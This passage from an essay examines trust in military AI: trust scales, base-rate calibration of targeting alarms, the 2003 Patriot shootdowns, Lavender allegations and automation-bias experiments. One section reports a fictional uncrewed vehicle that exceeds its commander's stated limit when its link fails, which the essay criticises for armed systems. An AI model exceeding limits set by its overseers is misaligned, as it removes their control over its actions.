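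Roff and Danks think autonomous weapons fit neither kind of trust. They mean machines that adapt to changing surroundings and make their own plans, which they expected in the near future. Such a machine may do something new even in a familiar place, so its past behavior is weaker evidence of what it will do next. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts, because it need not have anything like human beliefs or desires. Margarita Konaev, in *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, quotes their prediction that better adaptation and planning "will likely worsen the ability of warfighters to understand, and thus to trust" such a weapon. Roff and Danks suggest remedies such as giving the machine a specialist handler and training it with the whole unit.

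The argument about predictability is only partly right. Someone playing chess against a strong program cannot predict its next move but can safely predict that it will win. Similarly, a soldier might not know which route a drone will take but still have good evidence that it will not fire on friendly vehicles. But chess has fixed rules, while an enemy in war will look for conditions in which nobody has tested the drone.

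As for thick trust, developers build priorities into machines, and a unit could learn, for example, that its drone will abort rather than risk hitting a bus. That knowledge is useful, but it applies only to situations the design covers, while the sergeant's concern for his soldiers extends to cases that nobody thought to list.

### What people look for in a robot

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT*, the psychologists Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they built a questionnaire to study what people mean when they say they trust a robot. They showed people 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked whether each had more to do with trusting an agent to complete a task or with trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected the words to fall into two groups but found four. The last column below adds questions an operator might ask about targeting software.

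| Kind of trust | Dimension | Items | A question about targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Does it work as well at dusk as at noon? |
| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Can it tell a rocket launcher from a bus? |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Does the display show how uncertain the result is? |
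| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Does it hold back when civilians are near? |

People rate a robot on each item or mark "Does Not Fit", an option they choose more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. A later version adds a fifth dimension, benevolence. In the study behind it, 92 people sorted 41 words about trust into groups and could name the groups themselves. Fifteen called a group that matched the ethical dimension "loyal", so at least some people think of loyalty as part of moral trust.

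There is better evidence for two kinds of trust than for four dimensions. For *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle analysed the answers of 759 people who had read short stories about robots. In one, an airport robot chose travellers for pat-downs and a month later was disregarding the airport's procedures. Ratings for "reliable" and "capable" moved together, and so did ratings for "ethical" and "sincere". In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an experiment in Denmark, moral trust fell sharply after a small humanoid robot violated people's trust, while performance trust did not change significantly. But technical problems left only 14 usable participants, too few to show that performance trust held steady. The ratings in both studies record how trustworthy a robot seems, so a high moral score does not show that the robot has morals.

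Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the scale to argue that "Which weapon is more trustworthy?" is a bad question. He imagines a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of civilians nearby. Another strikes less reliably because its safeguards make it hold back when civilians are likely to die. The first scores higher on performance but is less ethical. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission, since a regular unit fighting another army may find a highly lethal drone trustworthy while peacekeepers may find the same drone deeply untrustworthy.

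One could reply that restraint does not make the system unreliable if its task is to strike only when a strike would be lawful. An army ought to specify the task that way, and much of what looked like moral trust in the machine then becomes trust that it will do its task. The remaining moral trust is in the people who wrote the specification. Wood himself says that safeguards can show that those who deploy a system sincerely respect the law.

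It also matters whose trust an army is trying to win. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) mentions military personnel, the public and allies. Civilians in the target area are not on that list, although they have the most to lose if the safeguards fail.

### How far to believe an alarm

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a machine performs in the conditions at hand. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), operators who trust a machine too much may overlook its errors, while those who trust it too little fail to use its capabilities and often create more work for themselves. Operators deciding how much to trust a machine usually need information that published accuracy figures don't provide.

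Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road and 50 are hostile. Software detects 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average it will flag 45 hostile vehicles and 47.5 harmless ones, so only about 49 per cent of the flagged vehicles will be hostile. An operator who has read "90 per cent detection" and treats each flag as 90 per cent certain trusts the flags far too much. Overall accuracy is an equally poor guide, because the software classifies nearly 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a version that never flagged anything would classify 95 per cent correctly.

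If *p* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flag is right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *d* at 90 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, the result depends heavily on the traffic:

| Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
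| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 49.95 | 2% |

The software is the same in every row. If the army tests it on equal numbers of hostile and civilian vehicles, 95 per cent of its flags will be correct, and a crew that watched those tests will expect far too much of it on a road full of civilians. The share of hostile vehicles can change overnight, for instance when refugees start using the road. Mud or camouflage can change the detection and false-alarm rates as well.

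A crew that finds half its alarms false may start to ignore them, which would also be a mistake, because a flagged vehicle is almost ten times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random. Only about one unflagged vehicle in 180 is hostile. The sensible response to a flag is to look again. If a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, also flagged the vehicle, the chance that it was hostile would rise to about 94 per cent. But the same software checking the same truck from the same angle will probably repeat its mistake, so the second check should come from a different sensor or a person.

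An example from Iraq shows the danger of overlooking how a machine's data was produced. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) reports that some units there used software to choose the safest routes for convoys. The software recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it had been one of the most dangerous in the area, and the software treated the resulting lack of recent attacks as a sign of safety. Even if the count of attacks was accurate, it meant little without a count of the convoys using the road.

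Calibration also requires someone to find out whether the machine was right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) points out that this is possible in principle when software identifies vehicles, but much harder when it writes plans or predicts what an enemy intends, because a plan may fail despite being the best one available or succeed by coincidence. He therefore proposes that commanders ask whether their people and software together understand a situation well enough and correct themselves over repeated decisions. He compares this to predators, which need to catch only some of the prey they chase. The comparison may suit a planning staff, which is his subject, but it would be a bad standard for a weapon, because other people suffer from its mistakes.

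### Doubt about a target

Whether a 49 per cent chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile is enough to fire arguably depends on the stakes. Suppose that destroying a hostile vehicle would save ten soldiers and that attacking a harmless one would kill two civilians. If *p* is the chance that a vehicle is hostile, an attack saves 10*p* lives on average and takes 2(1 − *p*). It saves more lives than it takes whenever *p* is above one in six, or about 17 per cent, and the flagged vehicle's 49 per cent is well above that.

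Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The protocol has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Danger to ten soldiers does not strengthen the evidence about this truck, so it does not remove the doubt. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage comes only after the attackers have established that the target is military. A cost-benefit threshold departs from the law by merging these two stages, so that the importance of destroying a launcher makes up for weak evidence that the truck is one.

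Soldiers do not need certainty, which they almost never have. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption that a person is a civilian only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information, and not in a way that overrode a commander's duty to protect his troops. The acceptable level of doubt may therefore depend partly on the circumstances, and states have not agreed on a percentage. But an alarm that is wrong about half the time leaves substantial doubt on any reasonable reading. In a 2020 article, Pfaff proposes that operators should have to justify trusting a machine's judgments, and that they may be responsible for violations if the justification is inadequate. A crew that fired in response to such an alarm without looking again would struggle to justify that trust.

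If a weapon has no communications link, somebody has to decide before launch how strong a target match the software needs, and the traffic may have changed by the time the weapon arrives.

### Subordinates who act on intent

Commanders already give authority to people they cannot fully predict. Under "mission command", which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0*, uses Ulysses Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman as an example. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army in front of him and damage the enemy's resources, and left the method to him. They had fought together at Shiloh and Vicksburg, so Grant had good reason to expect Sherman to understand what he wanted even in situations the orders did not mention.

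Hepworth and colleagues consider which principles of mission command carry over to machines. They answer yes for competence and risk acceptance, "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent and initiative, and no for mutual trust. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot return it. This matters practically as well as emotionally. The Special Warfare Center and School describes trust between commanders as mutual reliance, in which the superior relies on the subordinate's good faith and the subordinate relies on the superior to have done the necessary analysis. A lieutenant who doubts that analysis can question the order, which gives the commander a chance to correct a mistake. Nothing in ordinary targeting software would make a drone question a careless order.

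In a fictional example by Hepworth and colleagues, an uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply, and the commander approves this afterwards. The paper presents this as the kind of initiative one would expect of a human subordinate.

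That is a good outcome for an ambulance, but it would be alarming if an armed vehicle relaxed the limits of the area in which it may fire. A lieutenant who exceeds his orders knows he will have to explain himself, and a commander who knows him well can judge which limits he would never break. For a machine, somebody has to specify in advance which limits it may relax when the link fails.

Devitt's earlier paper, also called *Meaningful human command* (2023), suggests treating trust in military AI as an explicit contract. Trusting the system means believing that it will keep to stated terms, which investigators can check after an incident. This suits a machine better than Grant's letter would, though Devitt accepts that a contract may not account for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A contract may also ease a tension that McFarland describes in *Reconciling Trust and Control*. People who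 talk about trust accept some uncertainty about what an AI system will do, while lawyers usually ask how people will control it. Written limits can rule out illegal actions and still leave the machine some freedom, provided that it reliably keeps to those limits.

Supervision affects trust between people differently from trust in machines. Air University's *Mission Command* warns that constant oversight erodes trust between human commanders. Konaev argues that people trust intelligent machines only while they remain in control of them. Her main evidence comes from science fiction, which is a poor guide to how soldiers behave, and she acknowledges research suggesting that people readily accept the output of systems they do not understand. Still, it makes sense to supervise a machine more closely than a trusted officer, because a machine cannot take offense and operators learn when it fails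 by watching it.

### Opaque systems and their explanations

Wood argues that soldiers can trust a neural network even if nobody can read what it has learned, because they already trust colleagues without inspecting their brains. If such a weapon works in a wide variety of tests, soldiers can reasonably regard it as capable and reliable. If it also always holds fire when a target is unclear, they might even call it ethical in a loose sense.

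Trust does not require transparency, but a neural network is harder to understand than a human colleague. People can question a colleague, and they know a lot about how other people think, for instance that a frightened sentry is more likely to shoot at a noise. They have no comparable knowledge of the network, which may classify a thousand trucks correctly and then misclassify the next for a reason that would never occur to a person. This lack of understanding does little harm while conditions resemble those of the tests. When conditions change, the crew needs to know what the good results depended on, and more testing may be the only way to find out.

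"Explainable AI" is meant to help by giving reasons for a system's output. Suppose software flags a truck and highlights a long tube on its roof. An operator who can see that the tube is a ladder can dismiss the alarm. This works only if the software actually responded to the tube. Some methods produce explanations from a simpler model that imitates the original, and the simpler model may point to the tube when the original responded to the truck's colour. If the tube looks like a launch tube, the operator will then become more confident in the alarm for no good reason.

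Wood similarly argues that users have to trust the explanation as well as the system. He also thinks a wrong explanation can damage trust more than having none, because users without an explanation can tell that they have to judge for themselves. Experiments are needed to show whether people react that way. If they do, some of the damage may be useful, since people ought to lose trust in a system whose explanations are wrong.

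Explanations are most likely to help when the operator knows something the software does not take into account. In Iraq, a display reading "no attacks this month, and no convoys either" could have exposed the mistake in seconds without showing how the software worked. On the road with 50 hostile vehicles, a crew might learn more from being told how likely a flag is to be right in current traffic than from seeing a tube highlighted.

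## What accidents and experiments show about reliance on military machines

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and launchers for missiles that can hit aircraft or incoming ballistic missiles. In 2003 its software applied fixed criteria, so it was much simpler than today's targeting systems. But its crews, like those of newer weapons, had to decide very quickly whether to trust the information on their screens.

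### Two aircraft classified as missiles

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

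The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The missile battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

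The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the same battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

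On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. A command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then detected the same supposed missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the official summary concluded that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" and that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

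Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes that order differently in *Patriot Wars*. He writes that after the Tornado accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before anything fired, but the software stayed in automatic mode. When the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, the first available launcher fired at a false missile track. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's own seeker then found White's jet.

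If Hawley is right, a safeguard against the first kind of accident contributed to the second. The officer could hold fire but did not know, or had forgotten, that lifting the hold would amount to an order to shoot.

### Who answered for the deaths

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In White's case, a spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Both statements can be true, since a board's recommendation does not bind the commander who receives it. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers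 responsible.

The operators therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame for a whole system, but the inquiries did not assign the blame to anyone else. The Ministry of Defence lists the broad criteria, the weak rules of engagement and the missing equipment as contributory factors, but names no one who had to answer for them. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews while relying more on the automatic mode. He had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. The people who made those decisions had years to reconsider them, so they seem to have more to answer for than a crew that had one minute to decide.

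*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the software was developed. It traces the malfunction to a disconnect between army users and the contractors who developed Patriot, and argues that a better organisational culture in the army could not have prevented it. The overly broad missile criteria support this view. Hawley's account of the launch order fits both explanations, because either clearer software or better training would have shown the officer what the order would do.

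Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, only loosely describes the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had almost no contrary evidence, because the aircraft did not answer and they could not see the wider airspace. The army had left them little choice but to believe the screen. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if army officials count somebody at the console as human control.

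### Too much trust, then too little

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Department, compared Patriot's design with the war it was used in. The system operated largely automatically, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots mistakenly shot down two of these aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights, a rate that would look excellent in a test report. Yet Patriots made only 11 engagements in total, so about 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft.

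The board recommended giving operators more control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* agrees that the soldiers were in a poor position to question the sensors once the automation's assumptions no longer held.

The reaction to the accidents shows the opposite danger, that commanders may trust a machine too little. After White's death, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The system had been good at its main job, stopping missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if one had, people might have died because Patriot units had to wait for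 permission to fire.

Watching an automated system is also hard in itself. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that he worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are poor at staying alert while nothing happens, and a long record of success makes them less careful. The army started training crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

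To have good reason to doubt a machine, people usually need some knowledge that does not come from it. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov refused to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve at least hundreds of missiles. He is a hero because the alarm was false, but an officer who distrusted a correct warning would have been wrong. An army therefore needs its crews to have good reasons for doubt, and the Patriot crews' training gave them little help in finding such reasons.

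### Lavender and the 20-second check

Patriot crews had a minute because a missile would have reached them soon afterwards. Officers who approve targets from a list usually have more time, unless someone decides they should work faster. The best-known allegation of such haste is that users of Israel's Lavender system checked each target for about 20 seconds. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army had approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time.

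The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Lavender among deployed systems for command and targeting, but that does not show how officers used it. The allegation comes from anonymous sources, and the military has a strong interest in denying it. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would do much to settle the matter.

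If the sources are right, the check could not have done much good. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. The main purpose of the reported check was to confirm that a target was male. That would remove women whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who had a militant's name or old telephone. Most of the mistakes would therefore pass with an officer's approval. A review protects people only if the reviewer has information that could show the machine to be wrong, and 20 seconds leaves little time to look for any.

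AI-assisted targeting has since spread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that American forces used AI to help select targets in air strikes on Iran in 2026, and notes that civilian casualties there increased concern about such systems. Its evidence comes from journalists and monitoring groups rather than an official inquiry, and the reported deaths do not by themselves show that software chose a wrong target or that an officer failed to question it.

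### Following a robot that guesses

Experiments can show what people would have decided without the machine, which accidents rarely do, but so far they have mostly used simple stand-ins for military systems. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission with a robot adviser. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, the robot gave its own answer, and they could change theirs before choosing whether to fire a missile.

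The participants did not know that the robot's advice was random. When it agreed with them, they almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to these decisions. People who thought it more intelligent were more likely to follow it.

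Participants did not follow the robot blindly. Those who changed their minds had been less confident initially, and wrong first answers were more likely to change than right ones. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, the figures imply that participants gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones.

Participants would also have struggled to discover that the robot was useless, because nobody told them which answers were right. The robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in about four, and few people would notice the difference. Deferring to a partner who seems competent is not foolish in that position.

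Whether that much deference is too much depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose that the robot had been right with probability *r*, that its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, and that people deferred to it just as often. In about 58 per cent of cases they would adopt its answer wherever the two differed, so they would be right whenever it was. In another 34 per cent they would be right already and stand firm. Their final accuracy would be about 0.34 + 0.58*r*:

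| Robot's accuracy | Accuracy if people ignore it | If they defer as often as in the experiment | If they always follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 63% | 50% |
| 66% | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 86% | 90% |

The same habit counts as overtrust in the first row and undertrust in the last. When the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, people who sometimes overrule it do worse than people who never do, because they reject good advice more often than they catch a mistake. To judge its operators, an army therefore has to know how often each is right when they disagree with the machine, not just how often they disagree.

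The study's participants were not drone crews on a mission, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military target identification. But to make it feel serious, they first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study*. In a second experiment with virtual robots, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, people were just as ready to defer, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

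*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined who is most likely to defer to AI. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave them advice attributed to a person or to an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could turn undertrust into overtrust. The result does not show that it would, because the sample came from the general public and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in further ways. Expertise may not fully prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interface design can contribute to it even among highly trained users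 such as pilots.

### Advice about whose lives to save

While identifying a target has a right answer, Tossell and colleagues studied advice on a moral question in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025). Of 62 American military cadets, 41 worked for three months with a robot assistant in a command-and-control simulation, and 21 with a human assistant who did the same job. Each cadet then read about a war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse.

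The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, in nearly the same proportion whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Compared with their first answers, 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians and one less so.

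Some of the cadets who worked with the robot were scathing about it. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Yet as a group, the cadets with the robot changed their answers about as often as those with a human adviser. This suggests that people can rely on a source they say they distrust. An army therefore could not learn how much its officers rely on a system by asking whether they trust it.

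All the cadets got the two recommendations in the same order, and no group reconsidered the question without advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest difference between robot and human, and the cadets answered only one written dilemma. The influence may also have been shallow, because most of those who followed the first recommendation dropped it as soon as they heard the other side. A commander under time pressure may never hear the other side, which is a reason for software to present the main objection along with its recommendation.

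Pilots' reactions to a machine that acts wrongly by itself may depend on whether they think it is still learning. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who tended to see themselves as parents of a developing machine. They expected to feel responsible for its unethical actions while it was still learning, and thought they might go on trusting it. Once they considered it mature, the same actions would probably reduce their trust, and they would want to know what had gone wrong and hear that it was improving. These are predictions by a few pilots, most of whom had presumably never flown with such a machine. They still point to a risk that a pilot who makes allowances for a machine because it is learning will keep using it after it has proved dangerous.

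### Does feeling less responsible lead to worse decisions?

Many critics of military AI worry that operators who feel less responsible will also take less care. Salatino and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Officer cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be hurt. They decided without AI, with an AI that tended to favour attacking, and with a more cautious one. In the morally difficult cases the AI's advice influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved.

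A cadet who followed the cautious AI's advice could feel less responsible and also kill fewer civilians. The cadets' decisions depended on the advice they received, so feeling less responsible cannot by itself have made those decisions worse. It may still have made the cadets more willing to follow whatever advice they got, which would be dangerous only if the system gave bad advice.

Psychologists often measure people's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, by asking them to estimate the time between their action and its effect. People usually judge the interval to be shorter when they have acted freely. *Only giving orders* reports experiments in which participants pressed a key that could give another person an electric shock. Both those who followed orders and those who gave them showed less sense of agency than those who chose for themselves. Even without a machine,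 then, a chain of command can carry out a harmful act without anyone in it fully feeling that they did it.

Military experience does not seem to affect the sense of agency uniformly. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that orders reduced the sense of agency in civilians and senior cadets, but not in the other groups tested. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets showed less sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to benefit someone else, so in that case a weaker sense of agency accompanied better behaviour.

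None of these three studies involved AI, and a judgement about milliseconds is very different from a judgement about guilt. Salatino and colleagues also found that their indirect measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations, while the cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with AI. The two measures evidently capture different things. A better test would keep the AI's advice the same and change only how responsible people feel, for example by telling half of them they will have to defend each decision to a senior officer. If that half caught more of the machine's mistakes without rejecting more of its good advice, that would be strong evidence that a sense of responsibility improves decisions.

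Even if such a test found that operators felt less responsible for the strikes they approved, they would still be just as responsible for them.

### What the public will accept

In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from one to seven. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. People objected to removing the human mainly when the machine would kill, and were much more accepting of machines that analyse satellite images or disrupt communications.

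The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society. Its standardised coefficient, which measures the strength of an association on a common scale, was 0.63. The coefficient for moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was close to zero across the six uses combined, but −0.17 for the fully autonomous weapon. Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may want their own country to have a powerful technology that its rivals are developing.

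If people base their opinion of a weapon on their opinion of AI in general, a good experience with a chatbot could make them more comfortable with a targeting system whose error rate they have never seen. Their trust would be poorly calibrated even if the weapon turned out to be safe. However, the survey measured the general public's attitudes, so it is weak evidence of how a soldier would respond to an on-screen alarm with a minute to decide.

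### Mistakes without the machine

Soldiers also fire on friendly forces by mistake without prompting from software. The Defense Science Board's account of 2003 includes a third accident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. On 2 March 2026, during the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down US F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

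Bo's point that human and machine errors are hard to separate also applies to air forces. A mixture of problems, some systemic, contributed to the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shooting down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a clearer example. Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

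Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close combat on the ground. He argues that AI computes probabilities, whereas soldiers can judge what people intend. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. Both Patriot accidents happened in the sky, however, which is a problem for that distinction. In Ramos's own mistake, as in the one that killed White, several reports seemed to confirm each other and made everybody more confident in the wrong answer. Human judgement did not protect his men, but it meant someone could explain the decision afterwards and accept responsibility for it.

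Human mistakes are a good reason not to demand perfection from machines, but they do not show that a particular machine would do better. Showing that would require comparing crews with and without the machine in the same conditions, and counting both the friendly or civilian targets they attacked and the real threats they missed. The test should include jamming, false tracks and situations the designers did not plan for. It should also measure the crew and machine together, because software that performs better than the crew when each works alone can still make the crew's decisions worse if they follow it mainly when it is wrong.

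## Loyalty between soldiers and machines

In 2026 two wounded Ukrainian soldiers in the Kharkiv region were waiting for a ground robot to evacuate them when a strike destroyed it. Their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, drove to them in a pickup truck and brought them to safety, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Soldier Honored For Rescue In 'Kill Zone'* (2026). *How a Ukrainian commander sped through the ‘kill zone’* (Hnidyi and Peleschuk, 2026) describes him as a former science teacher who saw the two men stranded and knew he had to do something. Most people would call Polskyi loyal, but few would say the same of the robot, although it was also sent to help the two men.

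Ukrainian soldiers now use such robots routinely. The robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Soldiers who depend on a machine every day may come to feel something like loyalty to it and talk as if it were loyal to them.

### Loyalty and obedience

In The Strategy Bridge's *Professional Disobedience*, military ethicist Pauline Kaurin defines loyalty as putting the moral claims of some people, groups or ideas ahead of those of others because of a relationship or shared membership. Soldiers owe loyalty to their comrades and commanders, to the armed forces and their professional values, to the constitution, and to their families and fellow citizens.

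Obedience differs from loyalty because it can rest on fear or self-interest alone. Students obey a professor because they want a good grade, and may feel no special bond with the professor outside the classroom. Loyalty can even require disobedience, for example when a mother orders one of her children to hurt another. Kaurin gives a military example from D-Day in 1944. Two junior American naval officers saw that every tank launched around them had failed, so they kept their own tanks on board and carried them closer to the shore. They had no orders to do this, but it served the purpose of the invasion better than following the plan would have.

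Kaurin's hardest case is My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers, including Lieutenant William Calley's platoon, massacred unarmed civilians in March 1968. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Kaurin writes that he fired on Calley's troops, but in fact his crew never had to shoot. In her view, Thompson's loyalty to his fellow soldiers conflicted with his loyalty to the norms of the military community, which include protecting non-combatants, and he put those norms first.

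That describes Thompson's choice well but does not explain why he was right. Calley's men could have claimed to be loyal too, since they stood by one another. Kaurin cites General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, who said that soldiers must sometimes disobey for the mission's larger purpose, but only if they are "morally and ethically correct". Soldiers cannot judge by loyalty alone whether they meet that condition.

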